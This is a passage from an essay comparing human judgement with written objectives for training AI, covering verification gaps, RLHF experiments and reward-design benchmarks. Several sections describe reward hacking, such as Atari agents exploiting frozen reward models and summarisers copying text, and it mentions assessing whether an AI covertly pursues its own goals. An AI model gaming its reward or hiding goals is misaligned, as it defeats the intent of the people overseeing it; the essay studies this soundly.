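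Wentworth has the stronger case for training. "Send it back" is good advice for a customer, who can refuse to pay for anything unclear. But the 2017 method discarded pairs that the evaluator couldn't compare, so incomprehensible behaviour carried no penalty. Training also favours whatever the judge accepts, so flaws the judge can't see are more likely to survive than flaws in a random sample.

### When many answers are right

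Producing has another advantage when a problem has several correct answers. The Sudoku example doesn't show this because a proper Sudoku has only one solution. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that when there is a single correct answer, anyone who can find it can also check any other answer by comparing the two. Checking then can't be much harder than finding.

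The more correct answers there are, the easier it is to find one. If one possible answer in a million is right, random guessing takes a million attempts on average. If one in ten is right, it takes ten. Checking doesn't get easier in the same way, because the judge must still separate right answers from similar wrong ones. The paper compares this to a dartboard, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be difficult to trace.

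For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one of them an extra link. Deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure is much harder, and no known method is fast enough to put the problem in P. (The paper calls the problem NP-hard, but nobody has proved this.) Checking can still be easy when there are many right answers. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for instance, and you can identify them by their last digit.

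Much of what people want from language models, such as advice or explanations, has many acceptable answers. A cautious writer can stick to conventional answers, but a judge also has to decide whether strange ones are acceptable.

### Measuring the gap in language models

Researchers can measure how well one language model performs both tasks on the same questions. The results don't transfer directly to people, but they show how much the performance gap depends on the task.

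Checking an answer can take much less effort than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* reports that on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls, such as searches, to find a candidate answer and 18 to check it. These counts measure only effort, and the check could still be wrong.

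*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared tasks by accuracy and found two groups. In one, which includes Sudoku and 3SAT (a standard logic puzzle from NP), checking is easier than solving. In the other, which includes recalling facts, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. The paper's claim that there is no shortcut for checking the product of two matrices isn't quite right. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that one can check whether AB = C by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion, and repeating it makes an error as unlikely as one wants. So how easy it is to check an answer can depend on whether the judge knows a method like this.

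Davidson and colleagues did find a gap between recognising facts and producing them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models learned to recognise a true statement before they could produce the answer, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to recognise it. Judging may therefore need the same knowledge as producing, but less of it. The gap appeared at intermediate levels of exposure and mostly closed once a model had seen a fact often enough.

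The researchers saw the same pattern in a stronger model, GPT-5.4. When asked for the score of a basketball game from 2013, it was right 50% of the time. It accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time, averaging 84%. But guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a basketball score. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100, the model gets 68 for judging answers and 50 for producing them, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to 18.

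Knowing the answer also isn't always enough to judge well. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, their models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true.

Chandak and colleagues found almost no gap between judging answers and producing them on two widely used sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and MATH, and the smaller models were worse at judging. Their standard for judging was strict, because the model saw each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject every wrong one. A judge that is right about each option 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of questions with ten options, assuming its errors are independent. The models did far better when they could see all the options together and pick one. Evaluators who compare two behaviours have some of that advantage, although nothing guarantees that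 either behaviour is good.

Mathematical proofs are a harder test, since a proof is supposed to contain everything a judge needs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models expert-graded proofs of competition problems. They averaged the share of correct proofs a model accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored between 76.6% and 87.7%. The smaller ones came within about 10 points of the best, which suggests judging depends less on a model's size than solving does.

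When the models accepted a flawed proof, they sometimes repeated its bad step in their own reasoning, or filled a gap with their own argument and credited it to the proof. Naik and colleagues also told the models to check every step strictly. Most models then accepted hardly any flawed proofs, but they rejected so many correct ones that one model's score fell by 27.3 points. Sending back anything that looks doubtful can therefore mean rejecting correct work too.

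*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports results for deliberately weak judges that were allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On one set of problems, a single judge caught 54.4% of the invalid proofs. On two other sets it caught none, because it could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof.

A judge can be the weak point even when good answers are available. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a perfect judge choosing among all the attempts on the benchmark's leaderboard would find a correct solution for 98.9% of the tasks, while ordinary model judges gave competing attempts the same score 27% of the time. However, the 98.9% figure makes producing a correct solution look easier than it is. An agent that succeeds on only one try in 20 is unreliable, yet it has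 a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Practice at solving problems doesn't necessarily improve checking, either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to solve problems didn't make them better at checking their own solutions. Checking could be trained directly, but this required reference answers so that a program could mark each verdict.

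### A written objective is also a judge

These arguments are about whether judging is easier than *doing*. The theory of P and NP can't show whether judging is easier than *specifying*, because every problem in NP comes with a fast procedure for checking answers, which means the objective has already been specified. For Sudoku, the objective is the rules about rows, columns and boxes. The theory compares checking an answer against the objective with finding an answer that satisfies it.

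Wentworth's debate with his critics reached the same point through an example about refrigerators. He said that he couldn't write a test to identify the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, even with unlimited computing power. One reply was that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem until someone defines "best". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats tasks like this as a separate class, in which the information given doesn't determine which answers are acceptable. A person's judgement may help with these tasks where more computing power doesn't, if the person knows something that the written request leaves out.

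Anyone who can write a correct objective that a computer can run can also judge any behaviour by running it. So with a computer and the right data, judging is never harder than specifying, and it may be easier, since a person may judge well without being able to say how. But a person watching a video has neither the computer nor the data, and may judge worse than the objective would.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, which again studied models and not people. They used 164 programming problems and 2,464 attempted solutions, of which 1,560 were correct. In one condition, a model read a problem and a solution and judged whether the solution was correct. In the other, it read only the problem and wrote a set of tests, which the researchers ran on the same solutions.

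Judging solutions directly worked much better than writing tests for them. The researchers used the F1 score, which is 1 for a judge that accepts every correct solution and nothing else. The largest model scored 0.90 when it judged solutions itself, and its tests scored 0.59. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the tests rejected nearly all the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones, so they were too strict, like many of the human-written tests that OpenAI audited.

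Most of the faulty tests had sensible inputs but the wrong expected outputs. When the researchers replaced those outputs with the outputs of a known correct solution, the share of usable test sets from one model rose from 21% to 69%. Some of the other faulty tests required an error message that the problem didn't mention.

A second experiment gave the opposite result. The models saw 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". They scored between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged the words one at a time, and between 0.26 and 0.48 when they listed all the words that fit. When they wrote the rule as a short program instead, the program scored about 0.99.

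The difference is that the models had already been given a compact rule for the second task. The programming problems came as prose and examples, and the models had to work out what those implied. Chen and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 that answered without reasoning first. Reasoning closed the gap between judging and listing for the newer GPT-5.1, but didn't help it write better tests. For Anthropic's Opus, reasoning narrowed the gap on tests from 0.27 to 0.10.

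The experiments also support the argument about cases that nobody foresees. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models that reviewed the lists detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check an entry that is on the list, but has to think of a missing one unprompted, which is the same task the list's author failed at.

Judging has an advantage over specifying when a task has no compact rule and the judge can see what matters. When a compact rule exists, a written objective is usually better, and it can also use quantities that no person sees. A program can add up the fuel a car burns or count its collisions over a million simulated trips. Even the short formula for the backflip uses the commands to the motors, which nobody could determine from a video of the robot.

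## What happened when human judgement replaced the written objective?

Human judgement has worked quite well in place of written objectives for simulated robots and language models, and less reliably for video games. In nearly all of these experiments, though, someone other than the judges had written the objective. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can train AI systems by judging their behaviour, but weaker evidence that people are better at judging behaviour than at specifying it.

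### Hiding the reward function

To find out whether comparisons could replace a reward function, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had one and hid it from the agents. They chose eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and trained agents in three conditions:

- Contractors compared pairs of clips, 700 for a robot task and 5,500 for a game.
- A program compared the clips instead, and always preferred the one that earned more under the hidden reward function.
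- An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained directly on the hidden reward function.

The researchers then scored every agent with the hidden reward function. Any gap in score between agents trained on simulated labels and agents trained on the true reward comes from learning through comparisons. Any gap between agents trained on human labels and those trained on simulated labels comes from the people who gave the labels.

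In the robot tasks, training on 700 simulated labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, and training on 1,400 worked slightly better. The researchers attribute the improvement to the reward model also giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, however, so small differences mean little. One of the researchers provided the human labels for two of the robot tasks.

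### The judges had written instructions

The contractors were told what counted as good behaviour. For Hopper, their instructions gave first priority to moving the robot's centre to the right and used its height as a tiebreaker. These instructions were more or less the reward function translated into English. The experiments therefore show that people can apply a known objective by eye accurately enough to train an agent, but not that people can judge behaviour by criteria they would have failed to write down.

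The clearest success among the robots was Ant, a four-legged robot. Human labels clearly worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The original reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The improvement therefore came partly from a better written criterion and partly from human judgement, since the contractors could recognise "upright" without a formula for it.

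Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for large torques (the motors' turning forces), because a person watching a clip can't see torque. This made the comparison fairer to the human judges, but it removed a part of the objective that is easy to write as a formula. Large torques waste energy and wear out a physical robot, and an agent trained only on judgements of video would not be penalised for using them.

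### Enduro, Qbert and Pong

In Enduro, a racing game, the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that starts with random actions hardly ever overtakes, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the game score. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the result superhuman in *Learning through human feedback*.

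The advantage depended on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used A3C, which explores poorly in this game, and they noted that DQN, another standard algorithm, had done about as well from the score alone. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later reported a score of about 1,600 for DQN with simulated comparisons. A3C with simulated comparisons had scored 0. So the contractors had made up for a weakness in the algorithm, and there was nothing wrong with the game score as a statement of the goal.

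On most other games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results of a simulated set that had 40% fewer labels. The exception was Qbert, where only the simulated labels worked, so the problem was the human labels rather than learning from comparisons.

The suspected cause, that short clips of Qbert are confusing, can't be the whole explanation. Ibarz and colleagues used clips of the same length, about 1.7 seconds, and their agents trained on human labels did roughly as well at Qbert as those trained on simulated labels. Their reward model missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its totals over 1,000 steps tracked the game score well. The main difference was that their agents had first learned from recordings of an expert player. Perhaps competent play is easier to judge, or an agent that already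 plays well relies less on human judgement.

The endless volleys in Pong arose because labelling stopped early. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that an agent learns to seek out situations that nobody has judged if the reward model overestimates their reward. More careful judging would not have helped, because the labels in that experiment were simulated and all correct. The reward model needed labels for behaviour the agent had not yet produced when labelling stopped.

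### Why feedback has to continue

Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly. They combined the expert recordings with up to 6,800 comparisons on nine Atari games, then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The frozen models did not give significantly better results in any game than models that were still learning, even though a finished model ought to provide a better training signal. Results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly on the reward while failing the intended task.

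One source of loopholes is timing. A comparison covers a whole clip, so the reward model may learn the right total but assign it to the wrong moment. For example, it might give the reward just before the agent picks up a key instead of after. A new agent can then approach the key, back away and approach again, collecting the reward each time.

When labelling continued during training, such tricks showed up in the clips, evaluators marked them down, and the next update to the reward model removed the loophole. Ibarz and colleagues saw performance drop temporarily in these runs, especially with noisy labels, but found lasting reward hacking only when they had frozen the feedback. This result is the main argument for collecting judgements throughout training. The method relies on evaluators recognising the tricks, which was fairly easy in Atari games, where most of what matters is on the screen.

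### Mistakes and misplaced help

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Adding errors at that rate to simulated labels did little harm in most games but serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors' attempts to be helpful caused more trouble. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model learned this preference, so it sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this left it stuck repeating behaviour that made no progress.

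The experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty made the same kind of mistake. Rewarding apparent progress had helped in Enduro, but in the 2018 experiments human labels did better than simulated ones only in Beamrider, a shooting game.

Comparisons also don't directly record how much better one clip is than another, whoever makes them. An evaluator who never errs prefers a clip worth 11 points to one worth 10 just as reliably as it prefers a clip worth 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model failed to learn how much more the agent could earn by bringing a full load of divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. This was one reason the agent scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for an agent that had the same recordings and the true reward. In the 2017 robot tasks, however, comparisons worked much better than exact scores for each clip, probably because the scores varied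 so widely that they were hard to predict.

Training on the true reward produced higher scores than training on comparisons in seven of the nine games. The true reward had an advantage because it was available at every step, while the comparisons covered at most 340,000 of 50 million steps, or about 0.7%. Still, someone who already has a correct written objective usually has little reason to replace it with comparisons.

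There is better evidence that judging behaviour is easier than performing it. The expert player whose recordings the agents copied lost at Pong by an average of 8 points, while agents trained with simulated comparisons won by about 19. In Enduro, the agents beat the expert in every condition, including the one with human labels.

### The move to language models

Most of what people want from a language model has no built-in score like a game's. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In one task, the model had to continue a passage of fiction in a positive and happy style, and labellers picked the best of four continuations. Labellers preferred the model trained on about 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time.

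The researchers also trained a version to maximise the score from a program that had learned to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of cases, presumably because a score learned from product reviews is a poor measure of how happy a piece of fiction is.

Human judgement covered only part of this task. The labellers judged style, and a formula kept the text coherent and on topic. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward was

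$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the original model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times more probable loses 0.23, and one that has become a thousand times more probable loses 0.69. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1, so a small improvement in score didn't justify a large change in behaviour. The penalty also kept the model close to the kind of text that the reward model had learned to score.

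Ziegler and colleagues then trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% of the time for posts and 84% for articles. However, the models had mostly learned to copy. For articles, 98% of the sentences came straight from the source. Labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries.

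Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of articles and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But they had wanted summaries in the model's own words, and they concluded that the labellers had not been judging the quality they had in mind. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. The instructions therefore left out part of what the researchers wanted, as a written objective can, and the labellers did not make up for the omission.

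### Labels in batches

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues also compared a model trained on labels collected throughout training with one trained only on labels for the original model's output. Labellers preferred the model with continued feedback 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for posts. These margins may be partly noise, because labellers also preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 in 60% of comparisons on Reddit posts. Continued feedback made no difference on the simpler style task.

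Constant labelling was also hard to run. A fault in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time the researchers identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They recommended collecting labels in batches, and training the reward model and then the policy before collecting labels on the new policy's output.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) adopted this approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They also gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, which brought the labellers' judgements much closer to the researchers' own. They went back to Reddit posts and used a larger model and about 65,000 comparisons.

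In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers preferred the summaries of a model trained on human judgements to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A model ten times larger, trained to imitate the users' summaries, was preferred 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from length, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models trained on human judgements ended up writing the longest ones allowed. Correcting for length lowered the preference for these models by about five percentage points.

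Training on human judgements therefore worked better than imitation, but the imitated examples were casual summaries by Reddit users. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. We don't know how well a model would have done if labellers had spent the same hours writing careful summaries for it to imitate.

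### A reward model against a formula

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward model with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, the level of chance, when both came from the model trained on human feedback. The reward model still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time on those better summaries.

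The researchers then used each measure as an objective. They generated many summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked labellers how good it was. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward model.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing an explicit objective with a reward learned from human judgement, and the learned reward won clearly. But the explicit objective was ROUGE, an off-the-shelf formula based on overlapping words that was not designed to capture what these researchers wanted from a summary of a Reddit post. The labellers who judged the results also belonged to the group whose preferences the reward model had learned to predict.

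### From summaries to assistants

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. It started with GPT-3, a model with up to 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text. That objective is explicit and precise, but a model can be very good at continuing web pages without following instructions well. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on example answers and human preferences, and called the result InstructGPT.

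Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. These figures show that a well-defined objective can be a poor substitute for what users want, but they don't isolate the effect of human judgement, because the training used both example answers and preferences.

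Developers now combine human preferences with automatic checks, which can confirm the result of a calculation but not whether the explanation is helpful. Preference data therefore remains useful for qualities that automatic checks cannot assess.

### When the same people write and judge

In the benchmark experiments, the written objectives came from game designers, the makers of the robot simulator or the inventors of ROUGE. Testing whether people make fewer errors when judging behaviour than when specifying it would require the same people to do both.

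The backflip is the closest case of human judgement replacing a written objective. It was one of three behaviours that Christiano and colleagues taught without an existing reward function, along with making a two-legged robot run on one leg and driving level with other cars in Enduro. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to an OpenAI footnote, the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for Hopper, the simulated robot, and the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant".

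That is evidence that judging took less effort, and perhaps that it captured the intended task better, but the test was informal and covered only one task. The researchers supplied the comparisons themselves, had their own method to promote, and knew how they had produced each flip when they decided which was more elegant.

A controlled study would have each participant spend equal time writing a reward function and comparing clips, with half of them writing first and half comparing first. Other people would assess the trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. Hungry Thirsty would suit such a study because the correct score is known. The 30 experts who wrote rewards for it could have spent a second hour comparing episodes, which would have shown whether those who wrote faulty rewards also misjudged the episodes. The study would also need a task like the backflip, because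 Hungry Thirsty has a simple correct formula and gives people little chance to recognise something they couldn't have written down.

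## Which tasks can people judge reliably?

Human labels worked for most Atari games in the 2017 experiments and failed for Qbert, so how well people judge depends on the task. So does how well they specify. The two don't go together, which gives four kinds of task:

| | Easy for a person to judge | Hard for a person to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to specify** | Has the robot arm pressed the button? | Is the robot pressing too hard on a patient's arm? Will this borrower repay the loan? |
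| **Hard to specify** | Does this picture contain a bus? Does the robot walk naturally? | Is this new AI system safe to release? |

For the button, either method works and a program is cheaper. Human feedback is most useful for the bus and the natural walk. A written measure works better than a person's judgement for the loan if there are records of past loans, and for the patient's arm if the robot has a sensor. Nobody has a correct formula for the safety of a new AI system, and there is little reason to trust unaided human judgement of it either.

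### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from Jan Leike. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer succeeds.

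Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People correctly recognise a picture of a bus, even though they can't say precisely what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group, and think this explains why language models have become good at it. A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so collecting more judgements doesn't help.

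Their main example is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that a new AI system is *not* covertly pursuing goals of its own. Researchers can't safely test this by putting a powerful system where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well it predicts the system's behaviour after release.

They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. A reviewer could read every paper correctly and still badly misjudge how strong the combined evidence is.

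As evidence that expert judgement can fail in this way, Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through. The physicists had some reason to think that a wave needs a medium, but peer review won't catch an error that all the reviewers share, even a reasonable one. Physicists eventually discovered the mistake through experiments. Correcting errors this way works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In a safety assessment, people might discover the error only after a dangerous system has been released, when it may be too late to correct it.

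In practice, crisp and fuzzy tasks are harder to tell apart than these definitions suggest. The tests that OpenAI and METR examined often failed to separate good code from bad, even though coding looks like a crisp task. The essay *benchmarking real work*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy software tasks because these are hard to grade, and so make models look more capable than they are.

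The definitions also leave out the part of the table that covers crisp tasks people judge badly, because Bowkis and colleagues use "hard to supervise" only for fuzzy tasks. For example, the force of a robot's hand on an arm can be measured, but a person watching a video can't tell what it is.

### Rating robots on video

A study of automatic reward design gives the most direct evidence of how far people can judge robots by eye. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems that write reward functions by trial and error. Such a system does what most of the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues did by hand:

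1. A language model reads a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code, and writes several candidate reward functions as short programs. It doesn't see the reward function that comes with the task.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
3. The system assesses the policies. Some systems use the task's official score, and others show frames from a video to a model that can interpret images.
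4. The system usually keeps the best candidate, and the language model revises it in light of the results.

In the main experiments, the language model, Claude Opus 5, generally wrote eight candidate reward functions in each of five rounds, so a search trained 40 policies. A reward function can run without errors and still be bad. In one round on the button task, all eight candidates ran, but the resulting policies pressed the button anywhere from 0% to 89% of the time.

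The researchers compared six published systems on 21 simulated tasks and found few clear differences. Of 30 design features they tested, only four clearly helped. They then combined a few simple features into two new systems, which ranked first and second.

They also tested whether a high score meant good behaviour. Two people watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which system had produced each one. These raters judged how fully the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. The researchers then compared the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same clips. Both the ratings and the scores run from 0 to 1 in the table. The correlation compares rankings, so 1 means that the ratings and scores rank the clips in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

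| Benchmark | Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and moves objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple robots run, hop, swim, reach and balance | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot feeds, washes or scratches a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid robot walks or crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

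The averages show that the correlation drops for different reasons in the last two rows. On Assistax, people's ratings were too high. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. A robot trained on these ratings could earn high ratings just by holding that pose.

Force is even harder to see than contact. One policy for scratching an itch pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It scored well on the task's own reward function, so the written objective missed the problem too. But it scored poorly on a separate Assistax formula meant to reflect human preferences. Once someone thinks to check for excessive force, a program can measure it at every step.

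On HumanoidBench, people gave *lower* ratings than the benchmark, largely because of its reward formula. For walking, the formula rewards an upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low motor effort, but it doesn't require the robot to step like a person. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the available reward. Some of these nine flailed frantically, and the raters judged all of them unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of the training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards.

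People may therefore have been right even though their ratings correlated poorly with the benchmark. The low correlation may partly reflect how little the ratings varied, since an average of 0.10 means that most clips were near the bottom of the scale. People may also have made some errors here, because speed is hard to judge in a robot with a strange gait. For naturalness, however, 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. This is the study's clearest case of a quality that people recognise easily and a published formula doesn't capture.

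Raters found it harder to agree on naturalness when the robot was only an arm. People have watched other people walk all their lives, but they have no settled idea of how a robot arm should open a drawer. Across all the clips that both people rated, their rankings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness.

Claude Opus 5 also rated clips, and it was about as accurate as the people on poor policies. On policies with high scores, its average error nearly doubled to about 0.42, while the human error stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on such a judge gets its least accurate ratings when it has to tell a good policy from a very good one, which is when accuracy matters most. The model also scored clips in which the camera didn't show the outcome, which the researchers discovered only by looking at the clips.

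Both raters co-wrote the paper. They didn't know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people would be. The samples are also small. The correlation for Assistax could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. The gap between Meta-World and HumanoidBench is probably real, but the exact order of the four benchmarks may be wrong. The evidence that the formulas failed depends much less on who did the rating, since almost anyone would agree that hopping backwards isn't a normal walk.

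### When experience makes a good judge

Evaluators who can see the behaviour also need to know what to look for. Two psychologists studied when experience teaches people this: Daniel Kahneman, who had documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had documented its successes among firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what is going on or what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick, unambiguous feedback.

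Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When interviewers took them through particular cases, the nurses identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. These nurses had the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, and it was reliable because sick babies show regular signs and a nurse soon learns whether her suspicion was right.

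Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet the first condition, because the outcomes are close to unpredictable. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that this undermines the second condition too, since experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

Prompt feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients himself.

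Skill in one task doesn't guarantee skill in another, even within a profession. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which research had found expertise, including livestock judges, test pilots and accountants. He also listed occupations in which experienced people performed poorly, including stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

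People also can't tell from how confident they feel which of their judgements are skilled. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as confident about the next case. The BIRD ratings are weak evidence of the same problem. High-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark score, with an average error of 0.19, but low-confidence ratings (0.27) were no worse than medium ones (0.32), and the differences may be noise. Asking evaluators how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find their mistakes.

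People who label AI outputs often pick the better of two answers without ever learning whether the advice worked. The labellers in the 2020 summarisation experiments got regular feedback from the researchers, but this could teach them only to agree with the researchers.

Hiring experts may not solve this. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, builds automated judges from expert opinion. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein in support and say that intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and medical diagnosis arguably meet the two conditions, but Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the poor performers. They also report that experts who applied written standards to AI news answers agreed well, with scores of 0.83 and 0.69 for the quality of sources and 0.72 for neutrality, where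 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement doesn't show that the experts were right, because they could share the same mistake.

### When a formula does better

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. The predictions covered outcomes such as who would do well at college or attempt suicide. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in eight. There was no real difference in the other 65.

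They don't take this as proof that professionals are inept. The rules were often wrong too, because the cues in these tasks are weak. Statistical analysis detects weak cues better than people do, and a formula applies them the same way every time. In one study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A reward model is also a formula fitted to human judgements, so it may be more accurate than the individuals who trained it, except where they all make the same mistake.

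Experience may not improve a loan officer's judgement, because she never learns whether the people she turned down would have paid. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applicants would default, and that she correctly suspects 21 of them but also suspects 97 of the 970 who would pay. If she turns down everyone she suspects, she is wrong about 82% of them. Kahneman and Klein recommend using an algorithm here, and report that replacing loan officers has made decisions fairer, faster and cheaper.

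Formulas also outperform people at the other extreme, when a task is so predictable that a person's only likely mistake is a lapse of attention. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an airport's automatic transport system.

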